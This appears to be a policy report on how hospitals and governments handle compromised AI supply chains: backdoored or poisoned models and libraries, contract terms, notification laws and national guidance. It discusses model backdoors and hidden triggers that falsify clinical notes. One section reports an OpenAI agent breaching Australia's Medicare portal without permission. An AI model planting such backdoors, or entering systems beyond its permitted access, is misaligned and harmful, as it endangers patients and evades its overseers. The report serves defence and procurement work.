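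Rules should separate DeepSeek's own app from its weights. The app sends whatever a user types to the company, so blocking it protects data immediately, and an IT department can block it centrally. Australia's direction on DeepSeek names products, applications and web services. Those words clearly cover the app, but it is less clear whether they cover another vendor's product that contains a fine-tuned copy of the weights. A government that wants such copies removed has to say so and require vendors to name the model theirs was fine-tuned from. Otherwise, honest vendors will remove their copies, but others will have little reason to disclose theirs.

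### One tampered component from a trusted vendor

Hackers could plant a backdoor in one version of a model from an otherwise trusted vendor. The American definition of supply chain risk covers this case well because it includes sabotage by any person, and an order can name a product instead of a company. The British ground for exclusion fits poorly because a hacked supplier is not itself a threat to national security.

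Timing is a bigger problem. The European Commission lost its data within six days in March, so a process that gives the vendor 30 days to respond would have ended long after the theft. Section 4713's urgent procedure avoids that wait, but the department still gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. That may be reasonable for replacing a distrusted vendor, but it is far too long to leave a backdoor running. An order to stop using a product also leaves much of the work undone if it does not require agencies to rotate stolen credentials or recheck old decisions.

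Banning the whole vendor could make the clean-up harder. The vendor usually has the logs, the weights and the people who can work out what happened, and it has less reason to help a customer that has just banned it. Agencies might also have to give up the vendor's clean version of the component, which is often the quickest replacement.

The US already has a better tool for this case, the emergency directive, which CISA can issue to civilian federal agencies. CISA used one in December 2020 after hackers tampered with SolarWinds' software. The directive named the affected versions and told agencies to disconnect them immediately and report by noon the next day. Agencies also had to treat the machines that the software monitored as compromised and reset the credentials it had used or stored. They could not reconnect the software until CISA allowed it. The directive dealt with the tampering without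 deciding whether SolarWinds should remain a government supplier.

An emergency directive for an AI service could follow the same pattern, naming the model version or hash, any known fine-tuned copies and the dates of exposure. In practice, it would also need to bind the agencies' hosting companies, because they control most of the machines. It would not apply to an NHS trust or an American city hospital, but neither needs a national order to disconnect a tool from its own records.

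A vendor-wide order makes more sense if the vendor hides the breach, cannot show that its new version is clean, or keeps letting attackers back in. The government could set a deadline for the vendor to show that the new version is clean, and begin exclusion if it fails to do so. In the meantime, buyers would keep the affected version switched off, and the vendor would get the hearing that these laws normally provide.

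## How contracts and law divide responsibility between vendor and buyer

Most compromised components will never lead to a government order, so the hospital and its suppliers have to work out who repairs the damage, who warns whom and who pays. Their contracts settle some of this and legislation settles some of the rest, but several of the main laws are new, postponed or still in parliament.

### One poisoned library and a £2 million loss

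In this invented example, a volunteer maintains a free software library that an application vendor uses in an AI scribe, and an integrator resells the scribe to a hospital. Attackers steal the volunteer's password and publish a poisoned version of the library, which the vendor's pipeline installs. The attackers then take the key that the scribe uses to write to patient records. The hospital disconnects the scribe, hires temporary staff, rechecks old notes and writes to patients, at a cost of £2 million.

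The volunteer who maintains the library owes the vendor and the buyer almost nothing. The MIT licence, one of the most common for free software, provides a program "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". Most volunteers would fix the library and publish a warning anyway, but the vendor never paid for the library and cannot demand a fix or a warning.

| Party | What it has to fix | Whom it has to notify | Most it pays |
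|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Application vendor | The scribe and its own machines | The integrator | £200,000, the cap in its contract |
| Integrator | Its own systems; it has to make the vendor fix the rest | The hospital | £1 million, the cap in its contract |
| Hospital | Its records and credentials | The data protection regulator, and patients at high risk | Whatever it cannot recover |

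With these caps, the hospital recovers £1 million from the integrator and bears the other £1 million. The vendor, which chose to use the library, pays the integrator £200,000, a tenth of the total, and the integrator loses the remaining £800,000.

If the integrator's cap were £5 million, the hospital could claim its whole loss. But the integrator would then lose £1.8 million, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying. Even with a high cap, the hospital can recover only what the company or its insurer can pay, so it should also ask to see the insurance policy.

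The Crown Commercial Service's Core Terms, a standard contract for UK public buyers, cap yearly liability at "the greater of £5 million or 150% of the Estimated Yearly Charges". The Leicester and Northamptonshire scribe costs roughly £490,000 a year. If that contract used these terms, the cap would be £5 million, because 150% of the charges is only about £735,000. The 2024 attack cost Synnovis £32.7 million, more than six times that cap.

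Exclusions can reduce the payment further. Contracts commonly exclude "indirect" losses, and lawyers can argue for months about whether the losses from a cancelled clinic are indirect. If £500,000 of the hospital's £2 million loss fell under an exclusion, the hospital would recover £1.5 million at most, however high the cap. The hospital can avoid much of this argument by listing in the contract the costs it may claim, such as look-back reviews, temporary staff, new credentials and letters to patients.

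Before any of these limits matter, the hospital has to show that the integrator broke the contract. An integrator that promised only reasonable care could reply that a careful company would have installed the update too, and the hospital might then recover nothing. This defence would be fairly good after an attack like the one in March, when following the usual advice to update promptly brought in the malware.

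An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss, and it can apply even if nobody was careless. Vendors resist indemnities for poisoned libraries because they don't control the volunteers who write the code. But the vendor chose the library, could have pinned its version and can buy insurance against the risk. The hospital probably didn't know the library existed, so it seems fairer for the vendor to carry most of the loss.

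Under UK law, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, and a court can reject other exclusions in the company's standard terms if they are unreasonable.

### Terms to agree before signing

The hospital needs seven terms in particular. In the table below, "flow-down" means that the vendor must impose the same duties on its own suppliers.

| Term | What it should cover | Loophole to look for |
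|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Suspected as well as confirmed compromises, within 24 hours | The time limit starts only when the vendor has confirmed a breach |
| Bill of materials | A new list with every release, and a search of it on request | The list leaves out models or build tools |
| Audit | Logs, test results and an independent check after an incident | The right covers the reseller but not the company that runs the model |
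| Change notice | New models, instructions and filters | Cloud updates are exempt, as in the NHS contract with Palantir |
| Flow-down | Every company that handles the hospital's data or runs code for it | A large supplier has refused, and nobody told the hospital |
| Indemnity | The listed costs of cleaning up | The general cap also limits the indemnity |
| Right to suspend | Disconnection on reasonable suspicion, without a penalty | The right starts only after a proven breach |

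Notice periods add up along the supply chain. If the vendor has 72 hours to tell the integrator, and the integrator has 72 hours to tell the hospital, the warning can lawfully take six days. The European Commission lost its data in about six days. With 24 hours at each step, the warning would take at most two. A better clause would require every supplier that handles the hospital's data to warn the hospital directly, at the same time as it warns its own customer.

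The US Defense Department's standard cyber incident clause, long known as DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report incidents "within 72 hours of discovery" and to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Such images would be very useful to a hospital, which often cannot find out what happened once a vendor has rebuilt its machines. Contractors must also include the clause in relevant subcontracts.

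Flow-down has practical limits. Tandem Health is unlikely to persuade Microsoft to change its standard terms for one scribe, and a volunteer who maintains a software library has no contract to put the duties in. The vendor should have to tell the hospital which suppliers have not accepted the duties. It can then take on the missing duties itself, for example by watching for warnings about the volunteer's library.

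Specific duties are also easier to enforce. In October 2026 the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after an intrusion that may have exposed sensitive information about employees. *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor's failure to apply an available fix. If a contract gives the contractor seven days to install a critical fix, the buyer needs only two dates to prove a breach of contract. Both sides will need experts to argue over whether the contractor complied if the contract promises only "appropriate security".

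Removing a contractor, whether one worker or a whole firm, can slow the investigation. The contract should therefore require the contractor to hand over its logs and answer questions after it leaves.

### Four sets of government clauses

Several governments publish clauses that buyers can copy instead of writing these terms from scratch, but none of the four sets below covers every term a hospital needs.

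The UK's Modular Security Schedules are ready-made security terms, and a buyer picks the version that suits the risk and the type of service. The version for suppliers that develop software requires a "Modules Register", a list of the outside software modules in the code. The supplier must check each module for known flaws before using it and keep watching for new ones. These requirements would help a buyer find a poisoned library, but a model's weights and training data do not fit easily into a list of software modules. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed in June that government contracts use the schedules and said the government was considering checks that depend more on how critical a supplier is.

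The EU's model clauses for buying AI come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Experts working with the European Commission updated them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The clauses cover what ordinary IT contracts tend to omit, including data quality, human oversight and records of what the system did. They leave liability and payment to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches them still has to negotiate liability caps and exclusions.

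Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal departments on buying technology, publishes model clauses for buying AI systems and for suppliers that use AI while delivering something else, such as a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot. Few buyers would think to list the second kind of AI in their inventory, so a clause that makes suppliers disclose it helps buyers find it after an alert.

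The AI safeguarding clause from GSA, the US purchasing agency, is the most demanding of the four. Its first draft, from March 2026, gave contractors 72 hours to report an incident and made them responsible for their AI suppliers, including those that had not signed the contract. It also required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", nearly the same demand that Anthropic had refused from the Defense Department. GSA revised the draft after objections, but Will found from comments on the revised version that companies were still unhappy.

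| Clauses | Most useful part after a compromise | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Modular Security Schedules | Register of outside software | Written for IT in general, not for models | In use |
| EU model clauses | Records, data quality and oversight | No liability terms | Published in 2025; voluntary |
| Australian model clauses | Disclosure of AI inside other services | Each agency has to choose and adapt them | Published; optional |
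| US GSA clause | Responsibility for the whole chain of AI suppliers | Some suppliers may refuse to sell on these terms | Revised draft |

An English hospital could start with the UK security schedule for software developers and add the EU clauses on data and records. It would still have to write its own terms on model changes and who pays. Few hospitals have a lawyer who could do this well for every AI purchase, and they can hardly expect a vendor to accept 200 different versions. A national template would suit both sides better.

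### European rules on AI suppliers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. The provider must protect such a system against attacks including data poisoning and model poisoning. The provider also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access it needs from them. People who publish free tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from that agreement.

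A hospital is normally a deployer. If it has reason to think a system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. But the hospital becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes one substantially. It can also become the provider by using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to sort emergency patients could be responsible for defending the chatbot against poisoning without having its weights or training data.

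These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, a European hospital gets these protections only if it writes them into its contracts. Makers of general-purpose models already have some duties, but they report serious incidents to regulators, not to hospitals.

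The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, is further along. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72, and must also inform affected users. Marrs (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*, asks whether businesses can really report an attack within 24 hours. Most should be able to, because the first warning needs only basic facts. For a small vendor, the hard part is noticing the attack and having someone on duty to report it.

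Reporting under this Act could have helped with the clean-up after the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared in March, because an incident that puts malicious code into a product has to be reported even if the attackers have not used the code yet. It would not have stopped anyone from installing those versions, since they were online for less than three hours.

However, the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a hospital's AI. Medical devices have separate rules. The Act covers a vendor's remote computers if a product needs them to work, but probably not a service that people use only through a website. It also doesn't cover volunteers who publish free software without a business behind it. Most of the other duties, including secure design, start in December 2027. Regulators can then fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *UK to look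 at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026).

The third European law, the new Product Liability Directive, determines who compensates an injured person. Member states have to adopt it by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, so an injured patient would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Missing security updates can count as a defect. The manufacturer is still liable if a hacker exploited the flaw, and it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

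In the invented example, a patient injured by a falsified note could therefore claim against the application vendor. The volunteer would be exempt, and the vendor would be liable for the library it had chosen. This has roughly the effect of an indemnity, but only for the patient. The directive compensates individuals, so the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of its temporary staff.

UK patients have less certainty because British product liability law was written in 1987 for physical goods, and it is unclear whether software counts as a product. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, proposing to count software and AI as products. The government also promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin calls this the first such formal pledge by a British government.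 The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, has lobbied against making software vendors liable because it believes this would stifle innovation.

For now, an injured patient in Leicester would most likely claim against the hospital for negligence. The hospital would then try to recover the money from its supplier under the contract.

### Fines on suppliers and the case of Advanced

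A regulator can punish a careless supplier, but the punishment doesn't compensate the supplier's customers. In August 2022, attackers got into the systems of Advanced, an IT company that supplied the NHS, through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication (proof of identity in addition to a password). The attack disrupted NHS 111, the telephone line for urgent medical advice.

In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Advanced £3.07 million. The attackers had taken personal information about 79,404 people, including details of how to get into the homes of 890 people who received care there.

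The ICO's fine on Advanced was its first on a data processor, a company that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf. It showed in practice that a supplier cannot leave all responsibility for security to its customers. But the fine came more than two and a half years after the attack and was about half of the £6.09 million the ICO had first proposed. The money, about £39 for each person affected, went to the government, so a hospital that had paid for extra staff during the attack still had to rely on its contract with Advanced to recover the cost.

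Multi-factor authentication is an old and fairly cheap precaution, so the case was easier than most AI cases would be. A regulator would find it harder to call a vendor careless for missing a backdoor that no available test can reliably detect.

### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put more suppliers under direct regulation. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and that the Lords are due to look at the Commons' changes on 7 December. The Bill is close to becoming law, but hospitals will wait longer for its protection. In September, NCC Group's *Expert commentary* (2026) forecast that the new rules would be fully in force by 2028–29, because much of the detail will come in later regulations.

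Regulated organisations would have to notify the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and send both a full report within 72 hours. The duty would also cover incidents that could have caused serious disruption but have not yet done so. Shelby (2026) notes in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that this would include an attacker waiting inside a vendor's network. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

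Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier and regulate it directly. In Shelby's account of the Bill as it stood in March, the company would have to meet three conditions:

1. It supplies goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service, such as a hospital trust.
2. It relies on networks and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could significantly disrupt the essential service.

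The word "directly" could exclude much of an AI supply chain. Accurx supplies the Leicester hospitals directly, but Tandem Health works through Accurx, and ElevenLabs is one step further down the chain. The third condition may exclude the scribe altogether, because doctors can write their own notes. A laboratory company like Synnovis would be a much stronger candidate. Some AI vendors and their hosting companies may still come under the Bill as digital service providers, a group that includes cloud services.

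Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would have to notify customers who have probably been harmed by an incident, but only after sending the regulator their full report, so a hospital might hear nothing for three days or more. A hospital should therefore ask for 24-hour notice in its contract, because disconnecting a tool can be worthwhile even when the chance of compromise is only a few per cent. The delay does have a purpose, since a first notice may contain little more than the name of the service and might lead hundreds of hospitals to disconnect a safe tool.

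A genuine warning can also look like a fraud, since fraudsters too tell people to change their passwords immediately. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of UK adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. The survey comes from Exclaimer, which sells email products, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel in advance is sensible. The contract could name the phone number the vendor will call from and one the hospital can call back.

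Martin points out that the Bill puts no duties on software developers as such. A House of Lords committee complained in November that it also falls short on security standards (Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026)). The government separately plans to ban public bodies from paying ransoms and to require medium-sized and large organisations to report incidents (Business Quarter's *Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (2026)). A wider reporting duty would cover more AI vendors, but a report to the government helps a hospital only if someone passes it on.

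### US rules on devices and patient data

US device law gives hospitals more information about what they buy. Since 2023, companies seeking to sell a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials, including the open-source parts, and a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale. In the poisoned library example, the maker of such a device would at least have had to list the library before selling the device.

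Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the FDA, and five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to tell the FDA and the maker about a death that a device may have caused, and to tell the maker about a serious injury. These rules are about physical harm, so they would not normally cover a compromised device that leaked records but treated patients correctly.

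The health privacy law HIPAA covers leaked patient records. A vendor that handles patient data must notify the hospital or insurer it works for without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most. The hospital or insurer then generally has up to 60 days to notify the patients. If the breach happened at the vendor's subcontractor, the subcontractor first has up to 60 days to notify the vendor, so a patient could wait almost six months even if everyone met the final deadlines. Contracts can set much shorter periods, and hospitals have good reason to require them.

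A leaked access key can be enough to trigger these duties. In October 2026, Denver Health Medical Plan, an insurer that belongs to the city's public hospital system, said that a breach involving its vendor SquareML may have exposed the information of 238,000 people. *Vendor Key Leak Puts Data of 238,000 Denver Health Plan Members* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone could have used a leaked SquareML access key to open a database of personal and health information.

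HIPAA presumes that such an exposure is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. This rule favours patients and makes good logs valuable, because a vendor that can show nobody used the key may spare its customer from sending thousands of notification letters. If the vendor has no logs, the customer has to treat the data as stolen. Rotating the key stops later access but doesn't show whether anyone had already used it.

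The notification deadlines in the UK, EU and US differ from hours to months:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Supplier to hospital; hospital to the ICO | "Without undue delay"; 72 hours | In force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Regulated supplier to regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours, then 72 hours; some customers after that | In parliament |
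| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to authorities | 24 hours, then 72 hours | In force since September |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to authorities | 15 days, or less for the worst incidents | Postponed |
| US HIPAA | Vendor to hospital or insurer, which tells patients | Up to 60 days for each | In force |
| US device reporting | Device maker to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | In force |

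### The commission on AI in healthcare

In Britain, a vendor that changes the model behind a health tool may have no clear duty to tell the hospital. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government makes AI vendors report significant model changes to the regulator, NHS trusts and clinicians. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the minister named no existing duty and pointed to a commission that had not yet reported.

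The medical device regulator, the MHRA, set up that commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Its members agreed early on that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption, according to the minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting. The commission received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). Respondents were not a random sample, but many of them would have to work under the rules.

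MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, proposes a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. The recommendation that matters most for buyers, as described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, is that a manufacturer's contract with a healthcare provider should set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. The commission hopes this will stop frontline staff from "carrying the full weight" of responsibility after a tool goes into use.

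The National Commission also recommended clearer ways for manufacturers to report a model that is getting worse, fines for those that break the law, and work by the health department to ensure harmed patients can get redress. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Acceptance doesn't change any contract or create a duty to notify, so hospitals signing contracts now still have to negotiate these points themselves.

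Sharing responsibility can also mean that nobody takes it. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argues that the biggest risk is defining responsibility poorly rather than sharing it, which seems right. A clause requiring that "both parties shall maintain appropriate security" would not settle who must cancel a leaked key, or by when. Specifying both in the contract would leave much less room for dispute.

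Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors they could not realistically prevent. But its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, told Healthcare Management that it was disappointing that the commission had made no specific recommendations on product liability law (*'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). Her criticism is fair, because a better contract between a hospital and a vendor gives an injured patient no claim against the vendor.

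In the same article, Accurx's vice-president of clinical, Satya Raghuvanshi, says that the company reviews a random sample of notes every month and that clinicians sign off every note. Monthly sampling should catch ordinary mistakes, but it would rarely include a note that a hidden trigger had changed. The clinician would still have signed that note. A hospital could protect its staff by agreeing in the contract that a signature does not shift responsibility for tampering that the clinician had no practical way to notice.

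Part of the reform may also not apply to a scribe that only transcribes or summarises. The commission was advising on device regulation, and such a scribe is not a medical device under the current rules. The commission recommended updating the definition of a device, but unless the new definition includes these scribes, the contract will remain the hospital's main protection.

### The Medicare portal and an intruder without a contract

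All these contract terms assume the company with the information is a supplier. In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

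The agent broke in from outside rather than through a tampered component that the Australian government had bought, so this was not a supply chain compromise. The public accounts do not describe OpenAI as a supplier to the portal, and on that evidence no contract obliged the company to notify the government. Any contracts OpenAI may have had with other Australian agencies would not change this.

Australian privacy law would not have filled the gap either. It requires the organisation that holds personal information, not the intruder, to report a serious breach, and that organisation cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

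The government did not find out for about three months. OpenAI may not have noticed what its agent had done for some of that time, so it did not necessarily choose to stay silent for the whole period. Under the notice term suggested for the hospital, a supplier would still have had to call within 24 hours of finding out.

A government could close this gap by requiring AI developers to warn the owner of any system that their agents enter without permission. The UK has taken a small step in this direction. On 19 October, ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry. Developers would need to tell the system's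 owner as well as the government, because if only a ministry is told, a hospital's stolen credentials could keep working for weeks.

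## What national cyber security guidance asks of buyers and vendors

National agencies and standards bodies have published advice that hospitals and councils can use when writing AI contracts and emergency plans. Five documents cover AI in the most detail: the joint guidance led by Australia, a UK code of practice, the European standard that grew out of the code, Ireland's guidelines for public bodies, and an American guide for healthcare organisations. None of them is legally binding on its own. All five cover preparation, such as keeping an inventory, but only the American guide contains much advice on what to do when a model already in use turns out to be compromised.

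### Who wrote the documents and whom they bind

The Australian Signals Directorate published the joint guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is for large organisations, infrastructure operators and governments that develop or buy AI, and it lets them decide which measures to prioritise. The revision added sections on reviewing risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing how well models perform, according to the list of changes in the Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

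The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has 13 principles and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so even the "shall" items apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

DSIT took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the starting point for an international standard. The resulting standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, has almost the same wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard, but that deadline does not bind hospitals or vendors. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard. NCSC-IE, Ireland's cyber security centre, notes that other European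 standards bodies are preparing a separate standard for the AI Act's security requirements. A vendor that follows EN 304 223 therefore cannot assume it has met the Act.

A buyer can still make EN 304 223 binding by writing it into a contract, and ETSI has a companion document for checking whether a system complies with the standard. In the June 2026 answer on the Modular Security Schedules, published by UK Parliament, the minister said the standard would help the government use AI securely, but did not say that government contracts require it.

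The code and the standard assign most duties to "Developers", who create or adapt AI, and "System Operators", who put it into use. The Leicester hospitals are probably System Operators for their AI scribe. Accurx, which resells the scribe, is probably one too, because the definition includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. Both would then have the same duties and would have to agree who carries out each one. DSIT adds that companies which only sell models or components, without developing or deploying them, are "not likely to be in scope", though a hospital's only contract could be with such a company.

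Ireland's 2026 guidelines are for public bodies that develop, buy or run AI. NCSC-IE calls them "advisory rather than mandatory" and wrote them with smaller bodies in mind. The guidelines follow EN 304 223 closely but are written as questions that a public body can ask itself, grouped under seven principles.

The American guide is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is a private-sector coalition that advises the US government but cannot regulate. Its cyber security working group, which has more than 480 members including healthcare providers, insurers, drug and device companies and IT firms, published the guide on 15 April. According to the guide's disclaimer, its use is "neither required nor guarantees compliance" with the law. Staff of hospitals and of the device makers Philips and Boston Scientific contributed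 to the guide, so its demands on vendors were drawn up with input from both buyers and vendors.

Some official advice covers suppliers in general. The UK government's *Tackling security risk in government supply chains*, which is for government procurement and security staff, recommends a "risk allocation matrix", a table showing whether the supplier or the buyer is responsible for each risk. Such a table would be a good way to settle the overlap between Accurx and the hospitals. NHS England has also written an open letter to its suppliers about their shared responsibility for cyber security, according to HTN.

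The newest US federal guidance, which is also voluntary, offers little to buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported in October that agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency had urged developers of the most advanced AI to strengthen the closed environments where they test models.

### Who does what

The table compares the documents by duty. "Buyer" means the organisation that puts the AI into use, and "agreed" marks what the documents leave to the contract. The UK code and EN 304 223 share a column because their provisions are nearly identical.

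| Duty | Joint guidance | UK code and EN 304 223 | Irish guidelines | US health guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory | Buyer requires component lists and maintains them | Buyer and vendor each list their own assets and connections | Buyer keeps a record; vendor supplies a software list | Buyer searches for AI it already has; vendor supplies component lists |
| Verify origin | Buyer checks hashes and signatures | Vendor publishes hashes; buyer assesses outside components | Buyer checks incoming components against origin records | Buyer asks about data and models; vendor documents them |
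| Test | Buyer, before use and periodically | Vendor before release; buyer before use, with the vendor's support | Buyer, before launch and after changes | Buyer, in a test environment; vendor supplies its own results |
| Monitor | Buyer watches inputs and outputs | Buyer keeps logs; both watch performance | Buyer sets alert thresholds | Buyer tracks errors and overrides; agreed: vendor reports declining performance |
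| Isolate | No steps | No steps; agreed: support during an incident | Buyer tests an off switch; agreed: joint instructions | Buyer restricts or suspends the system; agreed: vendor takes part |
| Remove | No steps | Buyer can restore a good state; both delete securely | Buyer rolls back and revokes credentials; vendor confirms deletion | Buyer and vendor roll back; vendor certifies deletion |
| Report | Vendor, on discovery | Vendor reports threats it cannot resolve; no deadline | Buyer notifies regulators; agreed: vendor's deadline | Buyer notifies regulators; agreed: vendor's deadline |
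| Write contract terms | Agreed: audits, continuity, division of duties | Agreed: incident support | Agreed: notice, data use, duties at the end | Agreed: sample clauses for 17 areas |

One of the most useful requirements for finding poisoned models applies to developers. Under EN 304 223, a developer that trains on public data must record where the data came from, and should include each page's web address and the time it obtained the page. ETSI's reason is that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If researchers announce that somebody tampered with a website in the first week of March, a developer with these records can check whether it collected pages from the site that week.

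The developer must also publish hashes for model components that it makes available to others. The hashes help a hospital that downloads a model, but the duty probably does not cover hosted models.

For the inventory, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals look for AI they do not know they have by checking for network traffic to well-known AI services, searching the software inventory for common AI libraries, and comparing their medical devices with the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. These searches would detect a doctor using a public chatbot but miss a model inside a bought service, because the hospital's network shows only a connection to the vendor, whose computers contact the model.

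The documents differ most on when a vendor should report an incident. The joint guidance tells buyers to ensure that suppliers report incidents "upon discovery", but sets no time limit. EN 304 223 requires developers to tell System Operators about security updates and about threats the developers cannot resolve. It includes no general duty to tell customers about a compromise, so a vendor that repaired one quietly could argue that it had complied.

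The American guide has deadlines for security incidents, but they are inconsistent. Its section on contracts gives 24 to 48 hours as an example, while its section on incident response gives 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. A hospital that copies both could end up with a contract that contradicts itself. It should choose one limit, and 24 hours is the only one that fits both ranges.

### A compromised model already in use

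The joint guidance prompts organisations to write an incident response plan for their AI supply chain, but does not describe what should be in the plan. The agencies recommend quarantine only for outside data that an organisation has not used yet. They also recommend contract terms on shared responsibility, but do not explain who should disconnect what if, for example, a hospital learns that someone has tampered with the model behind its AI scribe.

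EN 304 223 goes slightly further by requiring Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for each AI system. It only recommends being able to restore a "known good state", although a recovery plan is of little use without one. The standard has no steps for isolating a model, and it leaves the vendor's help during an incident to the contract.

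The Irish guidelines are stronger on preparation because they call for tested off switches and named vendor contacts. NCSC-IE also says that when a public body retires a system, staff should revoke every credential and service account, securely dispose of the weights, prompts and outputs, and get written confirmation that third parties have deleted their copies.

That list is for planned retirement, and following it straight after a compromise could destroy evidence. NCSC-IE separately asks bodies to have a policy for keeping logs and evidence, which should prevent this if staff read the two together. A warning in the retirement checklist itself would be safer, since staff are likely to open that page in an emergency.

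The American guide is the only one with real steps for a live system. Hospitals should plan a response with four levels:

1. Limit how many requests the system accepts.
2. Restrict what can go in or come out.
3. Reduce what the system can do.
4. Shut it down completely.

The hospital also needs a plan for continuing patient care at each level. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that once an incident starts, the hospital isolate the system if necessary, switch to a fallback, and suspend the system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it on. The hospital should also notify the vendor and preserve evidence. To recover, it returns to a model version it has already validated, briefly retests it, and decides when to reconnect the vendor.

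Limiting requests slows down someone extracting data through a chatbot. It does little against a backdoor in a scribe, because the scribe is just as likely to falsify each note it still writes. The hospital would need to start at the third level by withdrawing the scribe's access to patient records, or go straight to a shutdown. The guide leaves the hospital to decide when to move between levels.

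The guide's incident section also has no warning that switching off a machine can erase the evidence in its memory. Its table of responsibilities lists both the chief information officer and the business owner as accountable for returning to an earlier model. A hospital that copies the table should choose one of them, or it may spend the first hour of an incident finding out who can decide.

None of the five documents explains how to recheck the decisions a compromised model has already influenced. The American guide tells hospitals to identify affected patients, but its incident section gives no method. The five documents also offer little guidance on how a buyer could confirm that a vendor has withdrawn a hosted model, beyond asking for a certificate. The advice that NHS England and CERT-EU issued after the March attacks was more practical, because it named the affected versions and the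 credentials to rotate.

### Whether small hospitals and councils can do it

There seems to be no published audit of how many hospitals or councils follow any of these documents. The closest official evidence is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which questioned UK businesses and charities between August and December 2025. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, gives these figures from it:

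| Practice | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| Review risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 9% |
| Review risks from the wider supply chain | 6% | 4% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 19% |

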